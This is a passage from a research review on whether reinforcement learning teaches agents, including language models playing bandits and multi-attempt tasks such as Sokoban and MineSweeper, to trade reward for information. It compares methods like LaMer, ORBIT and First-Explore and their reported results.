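That difference matters when mistakes are permanent. If Dactyl drops the cube during free play and nobody puts it back, the agent loses any later reward, so it would still learn to avoid the riskiest experiments. Gwern suggests resetting the simulation after free play, or telling the agent when free play is on. Another option is to vary the length of free play, with none in about half of the lifetimes, so that the agent has to work out whether mistakes currently count. Gwern acknowledges that free play only helps an agent learn about its present task. It does not help the outer loop find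 rare strategies that need a long and precise plan.

Researchers have recently tried leaving out early rewards when training language models. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for the answer to a question several times and reflects on each attempt before the next. They normally count the reward from every attempt but can set it to zero for attempts marked as exploratory. They found that this helped on ASearcher, which requires many rounds of searching.

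Nishimori and colleagues (2026) instead address exploration during training, by scoring a policy on the best of several tries. This can slow an agent's commitment to one action even when the rewards are certain. Suppose arm B gives a reward of 1, arm A gives 0, and the agent picks B with probability p. The score for m tries is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, and at p = 0.9 the incentive to raise p further is only a fifth as strong with two tries as with one. The formula also allows fractional values of m, and in a set of small video games their agents did best with m between 1.2 and 1.4. These agents had no entropy bonus, but their choices stayed more varied than those of agents trained with an entropy bonus. Slower commitment could give an agent more time to learn to use what it finds, but Nishimori and colleagues did not test the method on tasks that change from one lifetime to the next.

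### Whether the remedies change the question

The best policy explores in all three of Norman and Clune's tasks, and First-Explore earned more than any policy that never explores. The failures therefore refute only the assumption that ordinary training will find a policy that explores whenever the best one does. Whether an agent that needs one of the remedies has still learned to explore from reward alone depends on what that remedy changes.

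| Remedy | What it changes | What the final agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Rewards variety, then fades | Total reward |
| HyperX | Rewards novelty and poor predictions, then fades | Total reward |
| E-RL² and free play | Ignore early reward | Later reward |
| DREAM | Rewards information about the task | Later reward |
| First-Explore | Trains two policies and picks when to switch | Total reward, with one switch |

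Ignoring early reward can change which policy is best. When the unknown arm is good in only one lifetime in a hundred and a lifetime has 50 pulls, the policy with the highest total reward never tries that arm, but if the first pull's reward is ignored, the best policy always tries it. An agent trained with E-RL² learns how to explore from reward, but a person has decided that it should explore, so it could learn to explore in cases where exploring is a mistake.

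First-Explore comes closer to the original claim. It has no bonus for novelty or information, and the final choice of k depends on total reward, so in this example it should choose not to explore at all. But its designers built in the separate exploring and exploiting phases. In HyperX, a hand-designed bonus leads the agent to the right behaviour, and reward alone has to maintain that behaviour once the bonus is gone.

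In the two-arm example, reward alone could keep an agent exploring if it already uses information perfectly. Such an agent would lose almost 20 in reward over a hundred pulls if it stopped trying the unknown arm. But an agent that always takes the known arm, and would use information from the other arm badly, has no incentive to start exploring. Both habits are stable, so which one training settles on depends on the agent's initial behavior.

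A researcher could test this with Norman and Clune's bandit, where RL² explores well if the fixed arm's reward is 0. The researcher would train the agent with that reward, then raise it to 0.5 in small steps without changing the objective. If the agent kept exploring, the failure to learn exploration would come from the order in which it learned, and a better sequence of tasks could prevent it. If it stopped, reward would be too weak a signal to sustain exploration, even in an agent that already knew how to use what it found.

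## Language models trained with reinforcement learning on bandits

Reinforcement learning can teach a network trained from scratch to stop exploring before it has learned to use what it finds. A language model can already compare averages before reinforcement learning begins, and the text it learned from includes explanations of bandit algorithms. If other agents fail to learn to explore because of the order in which they learn these skills, a language model might avoid the problem.

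When a language model plays a bandit, a program prompts it with a description of the task and the results so far. The results are given either as a list of every pull or as a summary of each arm's number of pulls and average reward. The model writes some reasoning and then names an arm. The program draws a reward for that arm, updates the results and prompts the model again. The weights stay fixed throughout the lifetime, so everything the model has learned about the current arms is in the prompt. When the prompt contains a summary, the program has already done the counting that a recurrent network has to learn to do.

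### Models without bandit training

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a five-armed bandit. They varied the wording of the prompt, how it presented the history, and the kind of answer it asked for. Only GPT-4 explored well and then settled on good arms, and only when the prompt combined a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, a summary of the results, and an instruction to reason step by step. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60 percent of runs, meaning that it stopped choosing the best arm and never returned to it. When asked for a probability for each arm instead of a single choice, it avoided these failures but spread its pulls almost evenly to the end.

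The successful prompt told the model to explore, so its success does not show that the model explores without being told to. That success also depended on the summary. Replacing the summary with a raw list of pulls increased suffix failures from one run in 40 to five in 40.

A model can fail on a bandit because it explores badly or because it can't work out which arm looks best. Harris and Slivkins separated these two problems, testing the second by giving models a full set of results for five arms and asking which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the history got longer and the top two averages got closer, while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Some of the older models' apparent failures to explore were therefore probably errors in working out the averages. When the best arm depended on additional information shown with each choice, even the newer models did worse than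 a simple linear regression.

Harris and Slivkins tested exploration by asking models to suggest a few candidates from a huge set of options, such as possible titles for a research paper given its abstract. A standard bandit algorithm then chose among the candidates. The models' suggestions worked well, but the experiment didn't test whether the models would give up reward to gain information, because the bandit algorithm decided how often to try each candidate.

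### Training Gemma 2 on its own choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, play poorly. On bandits with ten arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried four arms on average and the larger two tried 6.5. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten pulls. Without written reasoning, all three sizes tried about a quarter of the arms.

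The smallest model also tended to copy its history. If one arm appeared there many times, the model chose it again up to 96 percent of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. The largest model mostly avoided this but still favoured the best arm it had already tried.

The largest model often acts greedily even after correctly calculating a better choice. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. Its calculations identified the right arm 87 percent of the time. After a correct calculation, it chose that arm only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. Reinforcement learning seems well suited to closing it, since the model already does the useful calculation and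 training only has to make it act on the result more often.

The two smaller models were trained with a policy-gradient method on the arms' rewards, with a penalty of 5 for any answer that did not name a valid arm. In the basic version, nothing in the reward favoured exploring. Regret fell for both models. The smallest model at first tried fewer arms than before training, but after 30,000 updates it tried 12 percent more. It also copied its history less, though it still copied an arm that appeared there very often. A model trained without written reasoning barely matched an untrained model that could reason.

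The trained models still explored less than UCB, so Schmied and colleagues tested several aids. The most effective was making the agent try every arm once at the start, after which the largest model almost matched UCB. They also tried adding 1 to the reward during training whenever the model chose an untried arm, which raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 percent and lowered regret. But the arms' average rewards were all between 0 and 1, so with the bonus an untried arm gave more reward on average than any familiar one. Even an agent maximizing only immediate reward should have tried them all. Gains from either aid are evidence that more exploration would have helped, but they don't show that reward alone can teach a model to explore.

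Trying every arm is not always best, however. At the paper's medium noise level, single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so one pull should move an agent's estimate of an arm only about 8 percent of the way towards the reward it saw. With 20 arms and 50 pulls, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB although they left many arms untried. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the lifetime of 50 pulls, which they consider too short for 20 arms, and a short lifetime is also a good reason to explore less.

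### Four ways to train the same model

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen and colleagues compared several training signals on Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their main bandit has five arms, each with an average reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Individual rewards vary around each arm's average with the same standard deviation. The prompt summarises past pulls and asks which arm to pull next, without mentioning exploration.

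The simplest signal is the reward that the chosen arm pays. It is noisy, because a bad arm sometimes pays well. The second signal removes the noise by scoring arm a as

(μₐ − lowest μ) / (μ* − lowest μ)

where μₐ is that arm's true average reward and μ* is the best arm's. The best arm always scores 1 and the worst always scores 0, but the trainer has to know the true averages. Under the third signal, the model earns 1 if it picks the arm that UCB would pick from the same results, and otherwise 0. The last method is supervised: the model learns to reproduce about 32,000 worked UCB calculations, each ending in UCB's choice.

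Reinforcement learning ran for 500 rounds, each with 64 bandits and 50 pulls per bandit, for a total of 32,000 lifetimes. For the first two signals, the discount factor between pulls was 0.95, so a reward 20 pulls later counted for 36% of its value. For the UCB-matching signal, the discount factor was 0 because the model only had to match UCB's choice on the current pull.

Chen and colleagues then tested each model on 64 bandits for 300 pulls, six times the training length. These are the results for the 7B model:

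| Agent | Average reward, first 50 pulls | Average reward, 300 pulls | Greedy frequency, first 50 pulls | Suffix failures from pull 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 49% | 0% |
| Plain reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 78% | 4.7% |
| Regret-based reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 84% | 6.2% |
| UCB-matching reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85% | 9.4% |
| Supervised imitation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 84% | 6.2% |
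| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 83% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 67% | 0% |
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 90% | 25% |

All four kinds of training brought the 7B model's performance close to that of the standard algorithms over 300 pulls. The trained models also handled ten arms, where the untrained model did much worse. But they did badly when noisier rewards made the best arm harder to identify, though the model trained on plain reward did slightly better than the others.

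The 3B model learned much less from plain reward. Its average over the first 50 pulls rose only from 0.39 to 0.41, and its average over 300 pulls rose from 0.43 to 0.69, still far behind UCB. It did much better with a teacher, averaging 0.81 over the first 50 pulls with the matching reward and 0.92 with supervised imitation. Duan and colleagues' recurrent network also learned more from imitation than from reward on 50 arms, because a teacher gives a clearer signal than noisy payoffs.

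A model can also get a clearer signal from its own best runs, without an algorithm to copy. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model play many times, trained it to reproduce its runs with the lowest regret, and repeated the process. However, someone still has to know the best arm to calculate regret.

### Did plain reward teach the model to explore?

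The evidence that the plain-reward model explores comes from its behaviour and its written reasoning, not its score. It had suffix failures in 3 of 64 runs, compared with 16 for the greedy algorithm, and it chose the arm with the best record less often. In its reasoning, it usually compared the averages and chose the highest, but when it picked another arm, it referred to how uncertain the arms were. Over 50 pulls, the length it was trained for, it earned 0.81 per pull, less than the greedy algorithm's 0.91, and over 300 pulls the two tied.

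Yet the untrained 7B model had explored even more. It passed over the best-looking arm on half of its first 50 pulls and on about a third of all 300, and earned much less reward. This model mainly learned from reward when to stop exploring. The smallest Gemma model tried too few arms at first, and training made it try more. The 3B Qwen model also started out greedy, with a greedy frequency of 86 percent, and training first increased its exploration and then reduced it. Reward can therefore increase or decrease exploration, depending on how much the model explores at the start.

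None of these models had to learn exploration from scratch. In one of the explanations that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the model names the UCB algorithm, which it must have learned from text. Bandit training can strengthen or weaken such a strategy. But exploration by these models is weaker evidence that reward alone can produce it than exploration by a network that starts from random weights and learns to give up reward for information.

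### A formula that can give up on an arm

The model trained to match UCB settled on a formula of its own, which appeared in 98 percent of its explanations. Standard UCB adds C√(log t / n) to an arm's average reward, where t counts all pulls and n counts that arm's. The model's version is

average reward + C√(log(n + 1) / n)

The only difference is that n + 1 replaces t, but this removes the guarantee that the agent will eventually return to every arm. In standard UCB, a neglected arm's score slowly rises because t keeps growing, whereas in the model's version it stays the same until the agent pulls that arm again.

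Suppose arm A has an average of −0.1 after two pulls, arm B has a steady average of 0.6, and the constant C is 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used for their UCB teacher. Standard UCB chooses B at first but returns to A after about 150 total pulls. In the model's version, A's score stays at 0.27 while B's falls slowly towards 0.6, so the agent never tries A again. That could be a serious mistake, because an arm with a true average of 1 averages −0.1 or less over its first two pulls about 6 percent of the time.

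The reward for copying UCB produced something else because a model can earn most of that reward by being greedy. Chen and colleagues point out that once UCB has tried the arms enough, it nearly always picks the one with the best average, and even in the first 50 pulls it did so 83 percent of the time. The few pulls on which UCB explores therefore have little influence on training.

Poor arithmetic may also have contributed. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote the correct formula but miscalculated the result, so training may have made it less likely to use that formula because wrong choices followed. The errors continued after training. In one example, the model wrote the square root in the formula but left it out of the calculation for three of the five arms, though one arm was so far ahead that the error didn't change its choice. When the model departed from its own formula, it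 took the greedy arm more than 86 percent of the time.

A model trained on rewards of 0 or 1 developed another formula with the same flaw, average reward + C/√n.

### Whether the training made the model too greedy

Chen and colleagues conclude that training produces "short-sighted, exploitative policies" which raise average reward at the risk of abandoning the best arm early. Their evidence is strongest for the UCB-matching model, which had suffix failures in six of 64 runs and whose formula explains how it could permanently stop choosing an arm. But this model was rewarded for imitating UCB, with no credit for later results, so its failures are weak evidence of what models learn from task reward.

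The evidence about plain reward is weak. Suffix failures rose from 0 to 4.7 percent, a difference of only three runs. If two agents are equally likely to fail, three failures will all fall on the same agent a quarter of the time. UCB also failed three times. The untrained model's perfect record is a poor standard, because random play would almost always match it.

The test also required behavior that the models had no chance to learn. They trained on 50 pulls, and the prompt does not state how many pulls remain, so at pull 150 they could not know that another 150 would follow. Over 50 pulls, UCB and the greedy algorithm earned the same average reward, so a model had little to gain in training from the extra exploration that helps UCB later. Lange and Sprekeler's grid agents likewise learned habits that suited their training lifetimes and did worse when the length changed.

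The greedy algorithm beat the plain-reward model, so the model had not found the best policy for 50 pulls, and its remaining failures may come partly from imperfect training. Chen and colleagues are right that such a model would be risky over a long lifetime, because abandoning the best arm loses reward on every later pull. But it's too early to attribute the failures to reinforcement learning in general. A fairer test would train some models on 50 pulls and others on 300, give the number of pulls remaining in the prompt, and check whether the models explore more when they have longer to benefit.

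### Larger and newer models

Recent models can play simple bandits well. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested three models on three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Without noise in the rewards, trying each arm once is enough to find the best one. When the arms had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had about the same regret as UCB, at 0.15 to 0.16 on a scale where always pulling the worst arm scores 1. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47.

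Misleading names could undo this. When the worst arm was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story in the prompt. OLMo's reached 1.00 in one case, meaning it pulled the worst arm every time. Gemini's regret stayed between 0.17 and 0.27 with these names, but rose to 0.56 with misleading descriptions of clothes. Each condition had only ten runs, but these effects are large. A model that relies on names has a strong prior belief about the arms, which reduces the need to explore when the names are informative but prevents exploration when they mislead.

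The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from text what size of reward to expect. A greedy agent whose estimates start at zero behaves similarly.

Language models often commit too early, even with only two options. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times which of two other agents to give a task. Over 30 runs, the language models mostly settled on one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they had settled on the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek almost always started with the arm called X. When the arms differed and the models' answers had little randomness, they chose the better arm at least 95 percent of the time. The better arm was X, so they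 could do this without exploring.

Models have similar difficulties in larger tasks. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models explored too little in three interactive tasks and often did much worse than simple hand-written rules. Giving the models more steps helped only slightly. Splitting the same number of steps between several separate runs helped more, perhaps because the runs committed to different options. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at long tasks and found limited exploration in 38. Because the sample included only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often the model explores well.

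A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it explores. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their reasoning, but their choices were no rarer or more novel when they expressed a stronger intention to explore. When they had a tool that estimated uncertainty, stronger intentions did go with more exploratory choices. The paper concludes that the models intended to explore but lacked the ability to do it well. In a simple bandit, the number of times an arm has been pulled already indicates how uncertain its value is, which may be why models find exploration easier there.

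The models named in these tests are smaller or older than the strongest available in late 2026, and most had no special training on bandits. More reinforcement learning will not necessarily help, because its effect depends on what the training rewards. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore three environments without a task and measured what share of the contents they found. After ordinary training to complete tasks, Qwen3-4B's average fell from 28.5 to 18.8 percent. An agent rewarded only for finishing its current task has little reason to learn anything the task does not require.

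## Language-model agents trained across repeated attempts

Developers mostly train language-model agents on one attempt at a time. The agent tries a task, a program scores the result, and the next attempt starts with no memory of earlier ones. In MineSweeper, for example, opening a cell with a hidden mine ends the game but shows where that mine is. That information would help if the agent played the same board again and still had it in memory. Ordinary training never allows this, so the agent gets no reward for finding information that only a later attempt could use.

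An agent trained only on task success may not benefit even when it can explore before the task begins. *Look Before You Leap* gave agents a separate stage for this. Those trained only on task success mostly gained little from it or did worse, while agents trained to explore gained in all three environments.

The alternative is to let reward from later attempts count towards earlier ones. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, do this with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, always from the same starting position, and remembers the earlier ones. Each attempt is an episode, and the three together are a lifetime. The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

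G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ γ_traj^(m − n) g(m, 0)

Here g(n, t) is the discounted reward from step t to the end of attempt n, and the sum runs over all later attempts m. The discount between attempts, γ_traj, works like γ_episode in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments. When γ_traj is 0, training scores each attempt alone. A success gives a reward of 10 and a failure gives 0. Ignoring discounting within attempts, at LaMer's default γ_traj of 0.6, a success on the second attempt adds 6 to the return of every action in the first, and a success on the third adds 3.6.

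The lifetime ends at the first success, so the agent can use what it learns in an attempt only if that attempt fails. Exploring is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a later success enough to offset a lower chance of succeeding immediately.

### What LaMer's agents learned

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on three tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can see the whole board. In MineSweeper, it has to open every safe cell on a six-by-six board with three hidden mines. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. After each failed attempt, the model is prompted to write a reflection on what went wrong and a new plan. Training makes the model more likely to write reflections that lead to success on the next attempt.

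The strongest baseline used the same policy-gradient method as LaMer (GiGPO), but on separate attempts. For each task, LaMer sampled eight lifetimes of up to three attempts and the baseline sampled 24 separate attempts, to match the amount of experience. The table shows how often each agent had succeeded by a given attempt.

| Task | Training | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
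| Sokoban | Separate attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Separate attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

LaMer's agent solved 40 percent of the MineSweeper boards it had failed once, and the baseline agent solved 6 percent. One reason is that the baseline had learned to play in nearly the same way every time. Jiang and colleagues had each agent play the same task repeatedly and measured the entropy of its action sequences. The untrained model's play varied most, the baseline's varied least, and LaMer's was in between. LaMer therefore kept more of the model's original variety than ordinary training did.

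The benefit carried over to new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agents trained on four kinds of chore, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. On two kinds not used in training, LaMer succeeded 81 and 50 percent of the time, compared with 58 and 36 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. LaMer also did better on harder boards, by about 10 percentage points with the most boxes in Sokoban and 5 with the most mines in MineSweeper. Training with LaMer took about twice as long, because the attempts have to run one after another.

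The size of LaMer's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares LaMer and GiGPO on the same base model. LaMer scored slightly higher on household chores (90 against 88 percent) but lower on Sokoban (69 against 72 percent) and WebShop (70 against 80 percent). The models in this comparison reasoned at length before acting, whereas Jiang and colleagues had switched off such reasoning to save time. Yang and colleagues were also testing LaMer as a rival to their own method, so they may have had less reason to tune it.

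### Whether the lower first score is the price of exploring

LaMer's agent succeeded less often than the baseline on its first attempt at MineSweeper and WebShop. That could be a sacrifice of the kind that a strict test of exploration looks for. The objective certainly favours it. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the success rates within one, two and three attempts, the average return is about

10[P₁ + γ_traj(P₂ − P₁) + γ_traj²(P₃ − P₂)]

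On MineSweeper, this gives 6.0 for LaMer and 5.4 for the baseline at γ_traj = 0.6. LaMer scores higher whenever γ_traj is above about 0.36.

But the agent may have been worse at first attempts because LaMer practised only eight per task in each update, while the baseline practised 24. More varied play could also lower the first-attempt score without being more informative. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer did better than the baseline on first attempts, succeeding on 48 percent of them compared with 39 percent.

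A poor start followed by a strong finish doesn't show that an agent explored, either. The success rate of Yang and colleagues' agent at Sokoban rose from 41 percent on the first attempt to 77 percent later. Sokoban has no hidden information, so a perfect planner would have no reason to explore. A weak planner can still learn from a failed attempt that its plan doesn't work, but it would learn this even if it had been doing its best to succeed.

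Researchers could test this more directly in MineSweeper by finding positions where one cell is safer to open but another would reveal more about the mines, and counting how often the agent opens the riskier cell. They could compare agents trained with γ_traj at 0 and at 0.6, keeping the memory and the number of attempts the same. If only the agent trained at 0.6 took such risks, and took them less often on its last attempt, it would have learned to give up reward for information.

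Jiang and colleagues did vary γ_traj, but measured success within three attempts. Values near 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, and values near 0.9 on MineSweeper, where they think assigning credit across more attempts better supports exploration. It is slightly odd that γ_traj = 1 was not best. A lifetime ends at the first success, so an agent trained at that value maximises exactly success within three attempts, again ignoring discounting within attempts. Lower values may have worked better because reward from a later success goes to every earlier action, whether or not it helped, and a lower discount factor reduces this noise.

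Yang and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, MAGE, rewards each attempt for its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the last attempt's reward, so low rewards on earlier attempts don't reduce the total. This resembles E-RL², which excludes the reward from exploratory episodes. However, Yang and colleagues used a discount of 0.6, which leaves the first attempt's reward with a weight of 0.4. MAGE's agents reached 77 percent on Sokoban and 100 percent on WebShop.

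### Separating credit from reflection

LaMer's agent differs from the baseline in more than its credit horizon. It also has a memory of earlier attempts, and it has practised writing reflections and acting on them. Jiang and colleagues tested several combinations, with these rates of success within three attempts:

| Agent | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no memory | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
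| Baseline, memory added for the test | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, past attempts only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| LaMer, reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| LaMer, both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Giving the baseline the same kind of memory closed about a third of the gap on Sokoban, a quarter on MineSweeper and none on WebShop. The rest of the gap can't all be due to the longer credit horizon, because the baseline had never been trained to use a memory.

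Reflection matters more on some tasks than on others. On Sokoban, LaMer without reflections did worse than a baseline with no memory. On WebShop, adding reflections to the record of past attempts made almost no difference, so LaMer's advantage there must come from something other than reflection.

Reflections alone worked better than reflections plus the full record on all three tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections alone give the agent more focused guidance. The full record may also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models that call software tools and found that seeing a failed call in the transcript made all six more likely to repeat it. An exact copy of the failed call was the models' most likely output in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Jiang and colleagues trained their agents on such records, which may have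 reduced this tendency.

Xiao and colleagues ran the cleanest test of credit between attempts, using a search agent. They trained one version in which earlier attempts got full credit for later rewards and another in which they got none. Both versions kept the reflections. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 46.0 percent with the credit and 43.8 percent without it. An agent trained on single attempts scored 43.5 percent, so nearly all of the small gain over that agent depended on the credit. The search agent is never told whether an answer was right, so it can carry forward only its own reasoning and the documents it has found.

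Putting more emphasis on later reward brought no further gain on these questions. Ignoring the reward from the first two attempts lowered accuracy on all seven sets, although it had helped on ASearcher.

Reflection can also improve without any change in how the agent explores. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trained only the model that writes the reflections. Success rose on nearly all the task types tested, none of which had appeared in training. Some of LaMer's gain could also come from better reflections on the same failures.

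A reflection can help an agent even if it contains nothing learned from the failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied language models that write programs for robots and retry when a program fails. With feedback on the failure, the models recovered from 85 percent of 252 failures within five retries, compared with 68 percent when they just tried again. But feedback from a different episode worked about as well, and so did one fixed piece of advice for each task. Jiang and colleagues could check for this in MineSweeper by giving their agent a reflection written about another board. This should remove most of the benefit if the agent is using what it learned about the mines.

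### Finding information or using it

An agent can improve over several attempts either because it gathers better information or because it makes better use of what it happens to see. Two other experiments, in which the agent is not asked to write reflections, help distinguish these explanations.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, with three attempts at each. The reward was the number of successful attempts, with no bonus for exploring or for random behaviour, but the prompt told the model to use information from earlier attempts. The paper compared this method, called ORBIT, with ordinary training on the same five games by testing both on two new games. On the third attempt, ORBIT succeeded in 55 percent of mazes and ordinary training in 45 percent. In Mastermind, where the player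 works out a hidden code from clues, the figures were 59 and 21 percent.

The maze results include a direct measure of exploration, the number of new squares a model visits on its second attempt after failing the first. The untrained model averaged 1.6, the model with ordinary training 4.1, and ORBIT 4.7, so ordinary training produced most of the increase. The comparison is approximate because each average covers only the mazes that model had failed, but it suggests that ORBIT's advantage does not come mainly from exploring more. ORBIT's larger lead in Mastermind is consistent with this. Each attempt allows only three guesses, so the agent usually has to combine clues from several attempts, and it gets clues even from guesses that are meant to win.

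In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) separated the two skills by switching agents partway through a lifetime. In one of their games, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. It plays ten rounds, and the answer always comes from the same small set. A good player starts with a binary search, which halves the range with every guess, and in later rounds tries the answers from earlier ones.

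A Qwen3-8B model trained on the total reward from all ten rounds earned 5.78 in total, while one trained on single rounds earned 3.36. In the switching test, one agent plays the first few rounds and another takes over with the full history. Having the first model play the early rounds raised the reward in later rounds by 1 to 17 percent, while having it play the later rounds raised that reward by 13 to 30 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from using the information rather than collecting it, although the shares differed in other games. This makes sense here because an agent that finds the number in one round has automatically collected the evidence it needs for the next.

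### What the pretrained model contributes

Pretraining gives a language model some ability to reflect and change its plan, but this alone helps little in these tasks. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 12.9 percent of Sokoban boards within three attempts without reflection and 12.1 percent with it. *VRL-Bench* (2026) compared three ways for untrained agents to learn from written feedback and found that none consistently beat retrying without memory. In tests by Mittal and colleagues, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash restarted a binary search round after round, even though the answer was always one of the same three numbers. However, the prompt did not mention a pattern, and these are no longer the strongest models.

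Training can build on what a model already does occasionally. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, had Llama 3.1 8B play ten kinds of interactive game, such as twenty questions and Battleship. They sampled many varied attempts at each task, then trained the model to imitate the quickest successes and to prefer them to worse attempts. On average, its success rate rose by 47 percent in relative terms. A version that had never trained on bandits identified the best arm after 20 pulls 62 percent of the time, up from 42 percent.

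This method, called Paprika, differs from LaMer in two ways. The model learns from a fixed collection of recorded games, and everything it finds out is useful within the same attempt. A good question in twenty questions helps the agent win that game, so scoring each attempt separately is enough to reward asking it. The bandit test doesn't require the agent to sacrifice reward either, because only the final answer counts, so pulling a bad arm loses nothing. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a base model that sometimes plays well, since otherwise the model has no good games to imitate.

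Other work trains exploration inside a model's reasoning, with no environment to interact with. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the ideas of meta-reinforcement learning to maths problems, where the model writes one long answer and a checker marks it right or wrong. *ReAPO* (2026) lets a model retry a problem after learning that its answer was wrong, and tries to reduce the number of failures before the first success. To simplify credit assignment, it assumes that a wrong attempt affects later ones only by being wrong. The paper calls this assumption overly conservative. The assumption also leaves out the reason for exploring in MineSweeper, where a failed attempt can reveal something the agent could not have worked out.

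*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies when a model learns to try several solutions before it commits to an answer. If each try fails independently with probability p, the chance that k tries all fail is pᵏ. With p = 0.8, that chance falls from 80 percent for one try to 33 percent for five. But extra tries are of little use if the model can't tell which solution is right.

Setlur and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks. The first was a number puzzle in which checking an equation is easier than finding one. Reinforcement learning led to longer reasoning with more attempts, and accuracy kept improving when the model could write up to 16 times as much as in training. The second was long multiplication, which the model was bad at checking. On this task, the same extra length raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points at most. After they taught the model to check its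 multiplication, reinforcement learning again produced longer reasoning, and the extra length improved accuracy.

They also found that penalising wrong answers was important. When they trained only on correct answers, the model's reasoning became less varied and it checked its work less. Limiting the length of the model's output too tightly was also harmful, because it forced the model to commit early on hard problems and taught it not to explore.

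The multiplication result matches the calculation for the two-arm bandit, where trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only if the agent is good enough at using what it finds. Setlur and colleagues taught the model that skill separately, and it then learned to explore through training on reward.
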